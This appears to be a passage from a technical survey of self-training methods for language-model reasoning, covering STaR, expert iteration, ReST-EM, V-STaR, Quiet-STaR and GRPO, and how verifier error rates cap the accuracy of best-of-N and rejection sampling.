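Later researchers often dropped rationalization for mathematics. Singh and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that it substantially increased the number of solutions that reached the correct answer through incorrect reasoning, and Koh and colleagues omitted it because it lowered accuracy. The idea is still used for other tasks. *See, Think, Learn* (2025), for example, shows a model the correct answer to a question about an image, asks it to explain why each other option is wrong, and withholds the answer during training.

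### The filter as a reward

Zelikman and colleagues show that STaR approximates reinforcement learning, which trains a model to increase its reward, although its steps resemble data cleaning followed by ordinary training. A model trained by reinforcement learning is called a *policy*, and the *policy gradient* is the direction in which a small change to its parameters raises the average reward fastest.

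Let the reward be 1 if the sampled answer a matches the key and 0 if it doesn't, and write this as 1[a correct]. For a question x, the average reward J is the probability of a correct answer, summed over all possible rationales r:

J = Σ p(r, a | x) · 1[a correct]

Training changes p but not the answer key, so the gradient acts only on p. For any probability, ∇p = p · ∇log p, which gives:

∇J = Σ p(r, a | x) · 1[a correct] · ∇log p(r, a | x)

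Because the gradient is a sum weighted by p, a developer can estimate it by sampling rationales from the model and averaging 1[a correct] · ∇log p. Samples with wrong answers contribute zero, while each sample with a correct answer contributes ∇log p, the same adjustment as fine-tuning on its text. Fine-tuning only on the samples with correct answers therefore follows the policy gradient.

STaR departs from this calculation in two ways. It takes the model's most likely rationale for each question rather than a random sample, which makes the estimate less noisy but biased. It also makes many updates on the same batch of rationales, although the formula holds only for samples from the current model.

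*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a second derivation, which helps justify the repeated updates. Let q be the model that wrote the samples and p the one in training. The success rate of p is the average, over samples from q, of (p/q) · 1[a correct]. Since u ≥ 1 + log u for every positive u, this is at least the average of (1 + log p − log q) · 1[a correct]. Only log p changes during training, and fine-tuning on the correct samples raises its average over them, so it raises a lower bound on the success rate. The bound equals the success rate when p and q are the same model and becomes looser as p moves away from q, which is a good reason to collect new rationales each round.

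Ignoring failures also keeps training stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that the objective then has an upper limit, since a log-probability can't rise above zero. Also pushing down the log-probability of wrong answers removes this limit, because a log-probability can fall indefinitely. But STaR learns nothing from its wrong answers.

### Results on questions in words

Zelikman and colleagues also tested GPT-J on two sets of questions in ordinary language. CommonsenseQA has five-choice questions about everyday knowledge, such as where a kitten in a cardboard box would like to be. GSM8K is the set of school math word problems that Brown and colleagues later used for repeated sampling.

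| GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting with rationales | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR nearly matched the 73.0% scored by a version of GPT-3 that was about 30 times larger and fine-tuned on the answers alone. The test had 1,221 questions, so each score has a sampling error of about 1.3 percentage points, and the two results are statistically indistinguishable. The comparison slightly favours STaR because the paper reports STaR's best result across rounds.

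The gain on CommonsenseQA also depended on keeping the worked examples in front of each question during fine-tuning, as the version that scored 68.8% did. Without those examples, STaR scored 60.9%, barely better than the 60.0% from training on answers alone, though adding rationalization raised it to 69.9%. So the rationales that passed the filter don't account for the whole improvement from 60.0% to 68.8%.

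GSM8K was much harder for GPT-J. After more than 30 rounds, STaR without rationalization had usable rationales for only a quarter of the training problems. Rationalization added rationales for just 0.5% of the problems, probably because knowing that the answer is 42 doesn't show which calculations lead to it. The final accuracy of 10.7% was still more than three times the accuracy of few-shot prompting.

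Koh and colleagues reran STaR on Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller but much newer model, and the advantage over ordinary fine-tuning varied by task. STaR scored well above fine-tuning on science questions (71.6% against 61.4%) and slightly above it on CommonsenseQA (72.2% against 71.8%), but below it on questions about whether one sentence follows from another (61.0% against 64.2%).

Zelikman and colleagues also tested whether the rationales themselves had improved. They took 50 questions that GPT-J answered correctly both with few-shot prompting and after STaR. For each question, they collected one rationale from each version of the model and one written by a person. Twenty crowdworkers each ranked the rationales for ten questions by how well they justified the answer. They were 30% more likely to rank the STaR rationale above the few-shot one (p = 0.039) and 74% more likely to rank it above the human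 one (p < 0.001).

The second result mostly reflects poor human rationales, which came from an existing crowdsourced collection. In one case, the human explanation for why fungus grows in a cave was that rivers flow through valleys. The comparison with few-shot prompting is more informative, but it is small and doesn't cover questions that the model got wrong.

### Where the loop stalls

STaR needs a model with some initial skill, because a model that never reaches a correct answer by reasoning has nothing useful to train on. Zelikman and colleagues found that STaR didn't work with the older and weaker GPT-2, even on arithmetic. How much skill the model needs depends on the task as well as the model. On GSM8K, none of Koh and colleagues' STaR variants improved Llama 3.2 3B, but they worked with Qwen 2.5 3B, a similarly sized model that is better at mathematics.

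In *RL-STaR*, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) worked out how much skill a model needs for this training to improve it, using a simplified setting. Suppose a problem has two steps, and two errors cancel out to give the right answer. If the model gets each step right 60% of the time, both steps are right in 36% of attempts and both are wrong in 16%. The filter keeps both groups, which make up 52% of attempts, and both steps are right in 69% of those it keeps. A model that copies this mixture exactly will get each step right 69% of the time. The next round raises this to 84%, and the one after to 96%.

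If the model only guesses at both steps, half the attempts that pass have both steps right and half have both wrong, so training changes nothing. If it guesses at one step but gets the other right 60% of the time, the guessed step is correct in 60% of the attempts that pass, and one round of training raises the model's accuracy on that step from 50% to 60%. Chang and colleagues proved that in longer chains, too, the loop can recover from one step at chance level but not from two.

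Chang and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 and other small models on tasks like converting numbers to binary roughly followed this pattern. When GPT-2 was at chance level on two steps, it still improved at the remaining steps but never came close to full accuracy. The researchers could use GPT-2 because they had first trained it to the required skill.

STaR can underweight hard questions even when the model is capable. Phan and colleagues trace this to the policy gradient. If P is the chance of answering a question correctly, the objective in STaR is to raise P itself, and ∇P = P · ∇log P. Compared with a method that raises log P, this gives a question with a 1% solve rate one-ninetieth of the weight of one with a 90% solve rate. Taking only the most likely rationale makes this worse, because a question contributes nothing if that rationale ends in a wrong answer.

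Phan and colleagues compared STaR with their own method, which does raise log P. They used each method to train a short prefix to the prompt of Google's PaLM 2-M. At the end of training on GSM8K, STaR had no valid rationale for about a fifth of the training questions, compared with about 1% for their method. They also found that STaR tended to memorise its rationales. On a collection of other reasoning tasks with about 150 training questions each, the model could reproduce one fixed set of rationales almost word for word, so the next round added little new material. STaR's average accuracy on these tasks was 62.0%, compared with 70.4% for training on answers alone.

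The imbalance between easy and hard questions persists from round to round. In Koh and colleagues' first ten rounds on science questions, easy questions entered the training data 10 to 13 times and hard ones once or twice. Across their six data sets, 91.2% of the questions in the most-trained quarter were still in that quarter three rounds later. Choosing harder questions more often reduced the imbalance but brought in 9% more rationales that GPT-4o judged to have flawed reasoning.

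To solve more of the hard questions, Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling several rationales at higher temperatures (0.5 and 0.7) instead of using rationalization. The resulting models were worse than those trained with STaR using neither method. Higher temperatures produced more rationales that reached the correct answer through incorrect reasoning. In arithmetic, the written working gradually became meaningless and learning stalled.

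This problem seems to depend on the strength of the model. Phan and colleagues sampled several rationales per question from PaLM 2-M at temperature 1 and trained the model on those that reached correct answers. The trained model scored 77.9% on GSM8K, compared with 53.5% for STaR. They suggest that a stronger model writes better rationales from the start, so fewer of its correct answers are accidents. Most later methods also sample several rationales per question.

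### Right answers from bad reasoning

STaR's filter checks only the final answer, so a rationale that passes may contain false statements, irrelevant facts or no argument at all. How often this happens depends partly on how easy the answer is to guess.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 five-choice questions, and its rationales are kept only if their answers match an error-free answer key. The model can solve 400 of the questions and guesses the rest at random. All 400 solved questions pass, and so do 120 of the 600 guesses, so about 23% of the 520 accepted rationales reached the right answer by chance. If the questions have only two choices, 300 guesses pass, and that share rises to 43% of 700 accepted rationales.

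Rationalization can increase the share of bad rationales. In the five-choice example, the model gets 480 questions wrong. If it writes a passing rationale for each after seeing the answer, 600 of the 1,000 training examples are for questions it couldn't solve. Some of those rationales may be sound, but the filter can't separate them from the unsound ones.

The same calculation gives a rough estimate for GPT-J's first round on CommonsenseQA. If the model either knew an answer or guessed at random, its few-shot accuracy of 36.6% would mean it knew about 21% of the answers and guessed another 16% correctly, so about 43% of the accepted rationales would come from lucky guesses. Zelikman and colleagues note that simple methods, such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question, can score about 30% without any reasoning. If GPT-J's guesses were that good, about three quarters of the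 accepted rationales would come from lucky guesses. STaR improved the model anyway, so it evidently works despite many bad examples. But Zelikman and colleagues regard two-choice questions as an obstacle and leave open how to filter out the bad reasoning.

Lucky guesses are rarer when the answer is a number, but errors can still cancel out. When GPT-J solved a GSM8K problem in far fewer steps than the reference solution, it had usually made mistakes and reached the right number by accident. One exception was a problem about a van carrying 180 bottles of cider, beer and mixtures of the two, which asks how many bottles the first house gets if it receives half of each kind. The reference solution takes seven steps, but the model correctly halved 180. A filter that rejected unusually short solutions would have discarded this correct solution.

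In Chang and colleagues' theory, rationales with wrong steps gradually disappear from the training data. But the theory assumes that the model's errors at each step are spread evenly over all the wrong possibilities. A real model can repeatedly use a shortcut that often gives the right answer, and the filter then keeps the shortcut in the training data every time it works. Zelikman and colleagues warn that STaR can amplify social biases in this way if they help predict the answers in a data set. Training only on successes may also make a model overconfident. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR often harms calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

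Stronger models still reach right answers through bad reasoning. *ContextRL* (2026) shows a model choosing the correct option in a physics question after mistaking two repelling magnets for attracting ones. *Gazal-R1* (2025) describes the same weakness in training on medical multiple-choice questions. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines a Qwen3-4B model trained on final answers and identifies six types of flawed reasoning in its solutions that reached the correct answer. In one type, "Miracle Steps", a crucial result appears without any derivation that the annotators could follow.

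Training on final answers can still improve reasoning on average, if sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that such training does improve reasoning, while *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) stresses that the improvement is not guaranteed. A developer who wants to reject bad rationales directly needs a verifier that checks the steps. Koh and colleagues point out that such verifiers need a lot of annotation and computation, whereas comparing a final answer with a key takes almost no work.

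## From STaR to reinforcement learning on checked answers

STaR alternates between finding good answers and training on them. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) had already applied this alternation, which they called *expert iteration*, to Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The "expert" is a slow tree search that simulates 10,000 continuations before each move. The "apprentice" is a neural network that picks a move without looking ahead. In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to produce positions, the expert searches for the best move in each one, and the apprentice trains to predict those moves. The newly trained apprentice then guides the expert's next search towards promising moves.

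The network became about as strong as the search it imitated, winning 87 of 162 games against it. A search guided by the network then won 97% of its games against the plain search. Running the network halved the search's speed, but this mattered little by comparison, since doubling the plain search's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%. After further rounds, the system beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program.

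The same cycle works for language models. Sampling with a verifier replaces the tree search, and fine-tuning on the accepted answers trains the apprentice. The improved model then finds correct answers to harder questions, which become the next round's training data.

### Many samples per question

ReST-EM, the method Singh and colleagues tested, replaces STaR's single most likely rationale with many random samples and doesn't use hints. It draws 32 solutions to each MATH problem and 64 to each programming problem, then keeps at most 10 correct ones per problem so that easy problems don't dominate the training data.

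"EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. The first reweights the model's distribution over answers by their rewards. With a pass-or-fail reward, this removes the failing answers and keeps the passing ones in their original proportions. The second step fits the model to the reweighted distribution by ordinary fine-tuning on the accepted samples.

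Repeating the cycle helped on MATH. Google's PaLM 2-L reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples. On programming problems, a second round lowered test accuracy, probably because there were only 2,342 training problems and the model overfit to them. Training on the model's own solutions also worked better than training on human-written ones, even when both sets had one solution for each of the same 5,000 or so questions.

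### A verifier trained on the wrong answers

ReST-EM still discards wrong solutions, which make up most of what a model writes on hard problems. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses them to train a verifier. In each of three rounds, the generator writes 16 solutions per problem, and an answer key or unit tests determine which are correct. The correct ones go into the generator's training data. The verifier learns from pairs of one correct and one wrong solution to the same problem. If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, the problem yields 4 × 12 = 48 pairs.

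The verifier starts as a copy of a fine-tuned generator. It then trains by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method more often used with human preferences. DPO makes the correct solution in each pair more probable relative to the wrong one, using the starting copy as a reference. The probability that the trained verifier assigns to a solution is the solution's score. The verifier can also score answers to new questions that the answer key doesn't cover.

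With Llama 2 models, V-STaR was 6 to 17 percentage points more accurate than earlier methods in mathematics and 4 to 12 points more accurate in programming. Part of that gain comes from extra compute, because V-STaR chose among 64 candidates while some of the other methods answered with a single sample. V-STaR's accuracy levelled off at about 16 candidates.

The verifier soon became worse at solving problems, even as it got better at ranking solutions, so V-STaR needs two models. Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, trained one model to solve problems and judge its solutions. During reinforcement learning, the model also learns to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether each of its solutions is correct, and the probability of "Yes" is that solution's score. With 512 samples per problem on MATH-500, accuracy was 4% higher than when a model without this extra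 training judged its own solutions.

### Rationales for ordinary text

All these methods need questions with checkable answers. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) avoids this requirement by training Mistral 7B, an open model, to write rationales inside ordinary web pages. After every token of a page, the model writes several short rationales and uses each to predict the next few tokens. The page's actual next tokens serve as the check. A rationale's reward is the log-probability of those tokens given the rationale, minus the log of their average probability across the rationales at that point. A rationale that makes the tokens twice as probable as average gets a reward of ln 2, or about 0.69.

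Quiet-STaR improved the model's direct answers to questions it had not trained on, raising accuracy from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA. But writing rationales after every token takes a lot of compute, and the rationales mostly helped with the tokens that were hardest to predict. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) adds further training stages, ending with reinforcement learning, so that the model can again predict text without writing rationales.

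### Comparing answers within a group

Quiet-STaR rewards a rationale for being better than others written at the same point in the text. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, similarly compares answers to the same question. It became the best-known algorithm for *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which an automatic check of each sampled answer supplies the reward. STaR collects a whole data set before each round of training, whereas RLVR updates the policy after every small batch and soon samples new answers from the updated version.

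How much a pass should change the policy depends on how surprising it is. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm, trains a second network to predict the reward and compares the actual reward with the prediction. GRPO saves the cost of that network by using the average reward of a group of G answers to the same question. Answer i, with reward r_i, gets the *advantage*

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

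where the mean and standard deviation are over the group. Suppose that two of eight answers pass and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each passing answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each failing one has −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable and answers with negative ones less probable.

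| Answers that pass, out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | no signal | no signal |

If all eight answers in a group pass or all fail, there is nothing to compare. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO called DAPO, which leaves out such groups.

GRPO also limits how far the policy moves. Let ρ_i be the probability of answer i under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. GRPO maximises the group average of

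min(ρ_i · A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i)

minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. The clip function holds ρ_i between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, making a passing answer more than 1.2 times as probable brings no further benefit from that batch, and neither does making a failing answer less than 0.8 times as probable.

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model, with no worked examples. Training took 10,400 steps, each using 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Simple programs compared final answers with a key or ran code against tests, and also rewarded the required format. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with a single answer, and a majority vote over 16 answers reached 86.7%. The rationales grew much longer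 during training and more often included checks of earlier steps, although the programs did not explicitly reward either change.

R1-Zero's rationales were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began training the final R1 on a few thousand readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning. One fine-tuning stage resembles STaR in that the model generates candidates and rejection sampling selects the good ones. With other material added, this stage used about 800,000 samples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Li and colleagues find GRPO-style training in many later reasoning models too, but warn against crediting the algorithm with all their gains, because the questions, verifiers and starting models also differ.

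### What the failures add

Filtering would train on the two passing answers in the example and ignore the six failures. If all eight answers began with the same sentence, filtering would make that sentence more probable, even though it appears in the failures too. GRPO would change the probability only of text that differs between answers. Its upward and downward updates to the shared sentence cancel, since 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58 is zero apart from rounding.

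Subtracting a constant from every reward lets failed answers contribute to the policy gradient without changing its average, because ∇log p averages to zero over the policy's own samples. It also makes the gradient estimate from a small group of answers much less noisy. When seven of eight answers pass, for example, the single failure provides most of the information about what to change.

Dividing by the standard deviation does change the average, giving hard questions more weight. With large groups, GRPO multiplies ∇log P by √(P/(1 − P)), where P is the chance of a correct answer. A question with a 1% solve rate gets about one-thirtieth the weight of one with a 90% solve rate, compared with one-ninetieth in STaR.

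Experiments suggest, but don't establish, that training on failed answers helps. *DeepSeekMath* compares GRPO with a method that also samples from the current policy but trains only on correct answers, all with equal weight. GRPO did better on both benchmarks, but its rewards in that experiment were graded scores from a learned model, so the failures may not explain the whole difference. Fine-tuning on accepted answers alone can also be competitive with reinforcement learning, according to work by Xiong and colleagues cited in *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Lowering the probability of answers can also make training unstable, so Quiet-STaR discards negative rewards.

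### Storing a search in the weights

Dorner and colleagues prove a formal link between training and selection. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. For a single question, the best possible policy gives answer y the probability

g(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where p is the original model. With an accept-or-reject reward, every accepted answer's weight is multiplied by the same factor, e^(1/β), and the rejected answers' weights stay the same. As β approaches zero, the factor grows without limit and the rejected answers vanish. The accepted answers keep their original proportions, so the policy approaches the distribution that rejection sampling produces.

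If the verifier accepts 25% of the original model's answers, the optimal policy produces an accepted answer 48% of the time when β is 1, 71% when β is 0.5 and 98% when β is 0.2. Rejection sampling needs four attempts on average to get an accepted answer, whereas the trained policy needs only one as β approaches 0. Its KL divergence from the original model is then ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. If the verifier accepted only one answer in a thousand, the divergence would be about 6.9 nats.

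Training can therefore store in the model's weights the answers that selection would otherwise have to find for each question, including any wrong answers that the verifier accepts. In practice, training falls short of this. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared six RLVR algorithms and found that the trained models' single-answer accuracy stayed well below the original model's coverage with 256 samples. The theorem also covers only the questions in training, so the policy has to generalise from those to answer new ones.

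When β is exactly 0, any policy whose answers are always accepted is optimal, including one that repeats the same accepted answer every time. The KL penalty preserves variety in the theorem, but *Reasoning Curriculum* leaves it out to encourage exploration. Losing variety can hurt results when someone samples hundreds of answers, though it makes no difference when they take only one.

Training can also build search into a model's weights. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* proposes training a model on written records of searches, then applying reinforcement learning. Textbooks usually print the finished proof without the failed attempts, so they give a model few examples of how people find proofs. After the proposed training, the model could explore and backtrack within one long rationale.

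### New abilities or more reliable ones

Yue and colleagues asked whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it solve familiar kinds more reliably. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. To measure what a model can solve at all, they used its coverage with many samples. The trained models did better with one sample, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 samples.

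Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the rationales for the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The original model had at least one valid rationale for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25.

Training can make a model more reliable while reducing its coverage. Suppose a model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Its average accuracy with one sample rises from 11% to 45%. But with 256 samples, its average coverage falls from nearly 100% to 61%, because it now seldom solves the second problem. This could happen if training favours an approach that suits the first problem but not the second.

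*DeepSeekMath* had already found that reinforcement learning improved majority voting without improving coverage. But Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM raised PaLM 2-L's coverage at every number of samples they tried, though the gain was usually largest for a single sample. ReST-EM may preserve more variety because it runs for only a few rounds and restarts from the original model each round.

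*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the view that training mostly draws out existing abilities. It examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model answered incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 samples, but this was an easy test because it already answered them correctly in 23.5% of single attempts. Much of the improvement came from better formatting, although longer training also improved reasoning modestly.

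A theoretical argument supports the same view. Training reinforces only answers that the policy samples, so it can never reinforce an answer with zero probability. The formula for the optimal policy gives the same result, since zero multiplied by e^(1/β) is still zero. But language models give every token some probability, so no answer has a probability of exactly zero unless the sampling software cuts off unlikely tokens. In practice, training can reinforce a correct answer only if that answer is likely enough to turn up during training.

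An answer that is too rare to turn up in sampling can become likely if the model learns its parts separately. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. The whole solution then appears once in ten billion attempts, which is too rare to find with any realistic amount of sampling. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model will solve the hard problem 35% of the time. STaR's arithmetic progressed in a similar way, from short sums to longer ones.

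*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a result of this kind on a family of synthetic problems called Manufactoria-HAS. The original model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of them with 128 samples each, but solved all of them after reinforcement learning in several stages. The paper also cites *ProRL*, in which Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model for unusually long and expanded what it could solve, particularly on puzzles made of letters arranged in two dimensions. Both results come from tasks on which the original model was very weak, so there was more left to learn than on GSM8K.

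*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses repeated sampling to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, adds guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both single-sample accuracy and coverage with 256 samples for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The result is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning creates abilities, because some of the new reasoning came from the teacher. Yue and colleagues also found that training on a stronger model's solutions can expand the range of problems a model solves.

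### Evidence that would separate the views

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as already having an ability. If a one-in-a-billion chance of success counts, then RLVR does little more than make existing abilities more reliable. If the model has to succeed within a realistic number of samples, then the Manufactoria result looks like a new ability. But the original model may have had a small chance of success on Manufactoria too, since a model with a solve rate of one in 10,000 would fail all 128 attempts about 99% of the time.

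A better experiment would sample the original model far more often, on new problems with exact checks, such as Lean proofs. It would show the required format in the prompt, so that a model doesn't fail only because of formatting, and exclude teachers and hints from training. If the trained model regularly solved problems that the original missed in a million attempts, training would have done more than make existing solutions more reliable. It would have done only that if the original could also solve nearly all the problems the trained model solved.

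Researchers could estimate even smaller solve rates by sampling solutions from the trained model instead of the original. For each correct solution, they would divide its probability under the original model by its probability under the trained model. The average of these ratios, with wrong solutions counted as zero, estimates how often the original model would solve the problem, but it misses correct solutions that only the original model writes. The ratios vary enormously for long rationales, so the estimate would need many samples.

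## How accepted wrong answers limit what more sampling can gain

Most verifiers sometimes accept a wrong answer, and every extra sample is another opportunity for this to happen. As the number of samples grows, the success rate therefore levels off below 100%, even when the samples almost certainly include the correct answer. The level depends on the verifier's error rates and on how hard the problem is for the generator.

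### The success formula

Suppose a system draws N answers to one problem, runs an accept-or-reject verifier on each and returns one of the accepted answers at random. If the verifier rejects all of them, the system returns nothing, which counts as a failure. Let p be the generator's chance of solving the problem in one attempt, t the verifier's true positive rate and f its false positive rate. The chance that a single answer is both correct and accepted is

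a = tp

and the chance that it is accepted, correct or not, is

s = tp + f(1 − p)

The verifier rejects all N answers with probability (1 − s)^N. If it accepts any, the one the system returns is correct with probability a/s, because picking at random among the accepted answers is the same as shuffling all N and taking the first that passes. Multiplying the two factors gives

success = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

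Iyengar proves this for independent samples and extends it to samples from several generators. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success approaches a/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct, called the *precision ceiling*. The table shows three cases, all with a true positive rate of 90%.

| Samples | p = 20%, f = 10% | p = 20%, f = 1% | p = 2%, f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 2% |
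| 5 | 54% | 62% | 7% |
| 20 | 69% | 94% | 14% |
| Ceiling | 69% | 96% | 16% |

If the model solves a problem 20% of the time and the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers, the success rate levels off at 69% by 20 samples, even though 20 samples include a correct answer 99% of the time. If the verifier accepts only 1% of wrong answers, the maximum success rate rises to 96%.

The verifier with a 10% false positive rate does much worse on a problem that the model solves 2% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 18 correct ones and 98 wrong ones, so the ceiling on accuracy is about 16%.

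The effect of difficulty is easier to see in odds. The odds that an accepted answer is correct are

p/(1 − p) · t/f

so the verifier multiplies the generator's own odds by t/f, which is 9 in this example. Odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4, but odds of 1 to 49 only become 9 to 49. For a 90% ceiling on the harder problem, t/f would have to be 441. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers could then accept only about one wrong answer in 490.

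Once the verifier has accepted an answer, drawing more doesn't improve the result, so the system may as well stop. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping at the first acceptance takes 1/s draws on average, which is 3.8 on the easier problem and 8.6 on the harder one. The paper also expresses the remaining shortfall in terms of *Youden's J*, which is t − f. Rearranging that result shows that the ceiling exceeds the generator's unaided solve rate by p(1 − p)J/s. If J is zero, the verifier accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, and selection gains nothing.

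With very few samples, wrong rejections can matter more than wrong acceptances. In the table, a single sample succeeds 18% of the time with a verifier and 20% of the time if returned unchecked. Iyengar finds a larger loss with a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. Always submitting the agent's single attempt solved 32.5% of the issues, while submitting it only if a model judge scored it at least 0.5 solved 25.1%.

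With N samples and a false positive rate of f, wrong acceptances lower the success rate by at most N·f compared with a verifier that makes the same wrong rejections but no wrong acceptances. For five samples and a 1% false positive rate, that limit is five percentage points, and the drop in the table is about one.

Like coverage, the ceiling has to be calculated for each problem and then averaged. If half the problems in a benchmark had solve rates of 20% and half had 2%, the ceiling with the 10% verifier would be 42%. Calculating it from the average solve rate of 11% would incorrectly give 53%. The false positive rate also varies between problems. When Iyengar ran 80,403 programs from CodeContests, the public tests accepted no wrong programs on most problems but a substantial share of them on a few.

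### Verifiers that return a score

If a verifier returns a score, the developer can raise the acceptance threshold, which lets through fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones. The *ROC* (receiver operating characteristic) *curve* shows this trade-off by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. It runs from the lower left, where the verifier accepts almost nothing, to the upper right, where it accepts everything.

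Write T(F) for the true positive rate when the false positive rate is F. Rejection sampling draws answers until one passes the threshold, so its accuracy is the precision at that threshold:

accuracy = pT(F) / (pT(F) + (1 − p)F)

Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a given problem, the accuracy of rejection sampling and best-of-N depends only on p and the verifier's ROC curve. A small reward model and a large reasoning judge with the same curve would therefore give equally accurate results.

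To get the highest accuracy from rejection sampling, a developer would normally keep raising the threshold. This moves the verifier towards the lower left corner of the curve, where T and F both approach zero and their ratio approaches the slope of the curve at the origin, T′(0). The accuracy then approaches

limit = pT′(0) / (pT′(0) + 1 − p)

With a solve rate of 20%, a slope of 9 gives a limit of 69% and a slope of 100 gives 96%. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong answer, the curve starts above zero and the limit is 100%. If only wrong answers get the highest scores, the limit is zero.

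Best-of-N has the same limit, because the winner of a very large pool comes from the extreme top of the scoring scale. A scorer can therefore be good on average and still be a poor choice for best-of-N. Iyengar tested a score that combines many weaker verifiers. On MATH-500, the highest-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection with model judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was right only about 43% of the time, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call.

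Rejection sampling reaches the limit with less computation than best-of-N. With a perfect verifier and a solve rate of 20%, rejection sampling always ends with a correct answer and needs 1/p = 5 draws on average. Best-of-5 also uses five draws but succeeds only 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% of the time. Rejection sampling does better because it stops at the first correct answer, and the draws this saves offset the runs that need more than five.

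Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of draws if the ROC curve is *concave*, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right. In their experiments on GSM8K and MATH-500, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator and larger Qwen3 models as verifiers, rejection sampling was more accurate at small budgets and about as accurate as best-of-N at larger ones. But rejection sampling takes an unpredictable number of draws and is hard to run in parallel, so best-of-N can be the better choice when a user is waiting.

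### Why a small trial can mislead

A developer might want to try a verifier with a few samples per question before paying for hundreds. Suppose there are two pass-or-fail checkers and a generator whose answers are correct 20% of the time. The strict checker accepts 60% of correct answers and no wrong ones. The lenient checker accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If a checker rejects every answer, the system returns one at random.

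| Samples | Strict checker | Lenient checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 38% | 36% |
| 5 | 52% | 44% |
| 10 | 75% | 49% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 50% |

With two samples the checkers are exactly equal, because the accuracy of best-of-2 with a pass-or-fail checker is

p + p(1 − p)J

and J is 0.6 for both. With many samples, accuracy depends on t/f instead, which is 4 for the lenient checker and infinite for the strict one.

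Dorner and colleagues show that, in general, a verifier's accuracy at small budgets barely constrains its accuracy at large ones. Results with lenient thresholds depend on the upper right of the ROC curve and results with strict thresholds on the lower left, and the curve's shape in one corner barely limits its shape in the other. For any verifier whose best-of-N accuracy stays below 100% in the long run, there are others that give nearly the same results up to a given budget and then approach either 0% or 100%. If the ROC curve is assumed to be concave, accuracy can't decline, but it can still rise to 100%.

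A mild version of this appeared on GSM8K. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good verifiers at small budgets, but a noticeable gap opened between them at larger ones.

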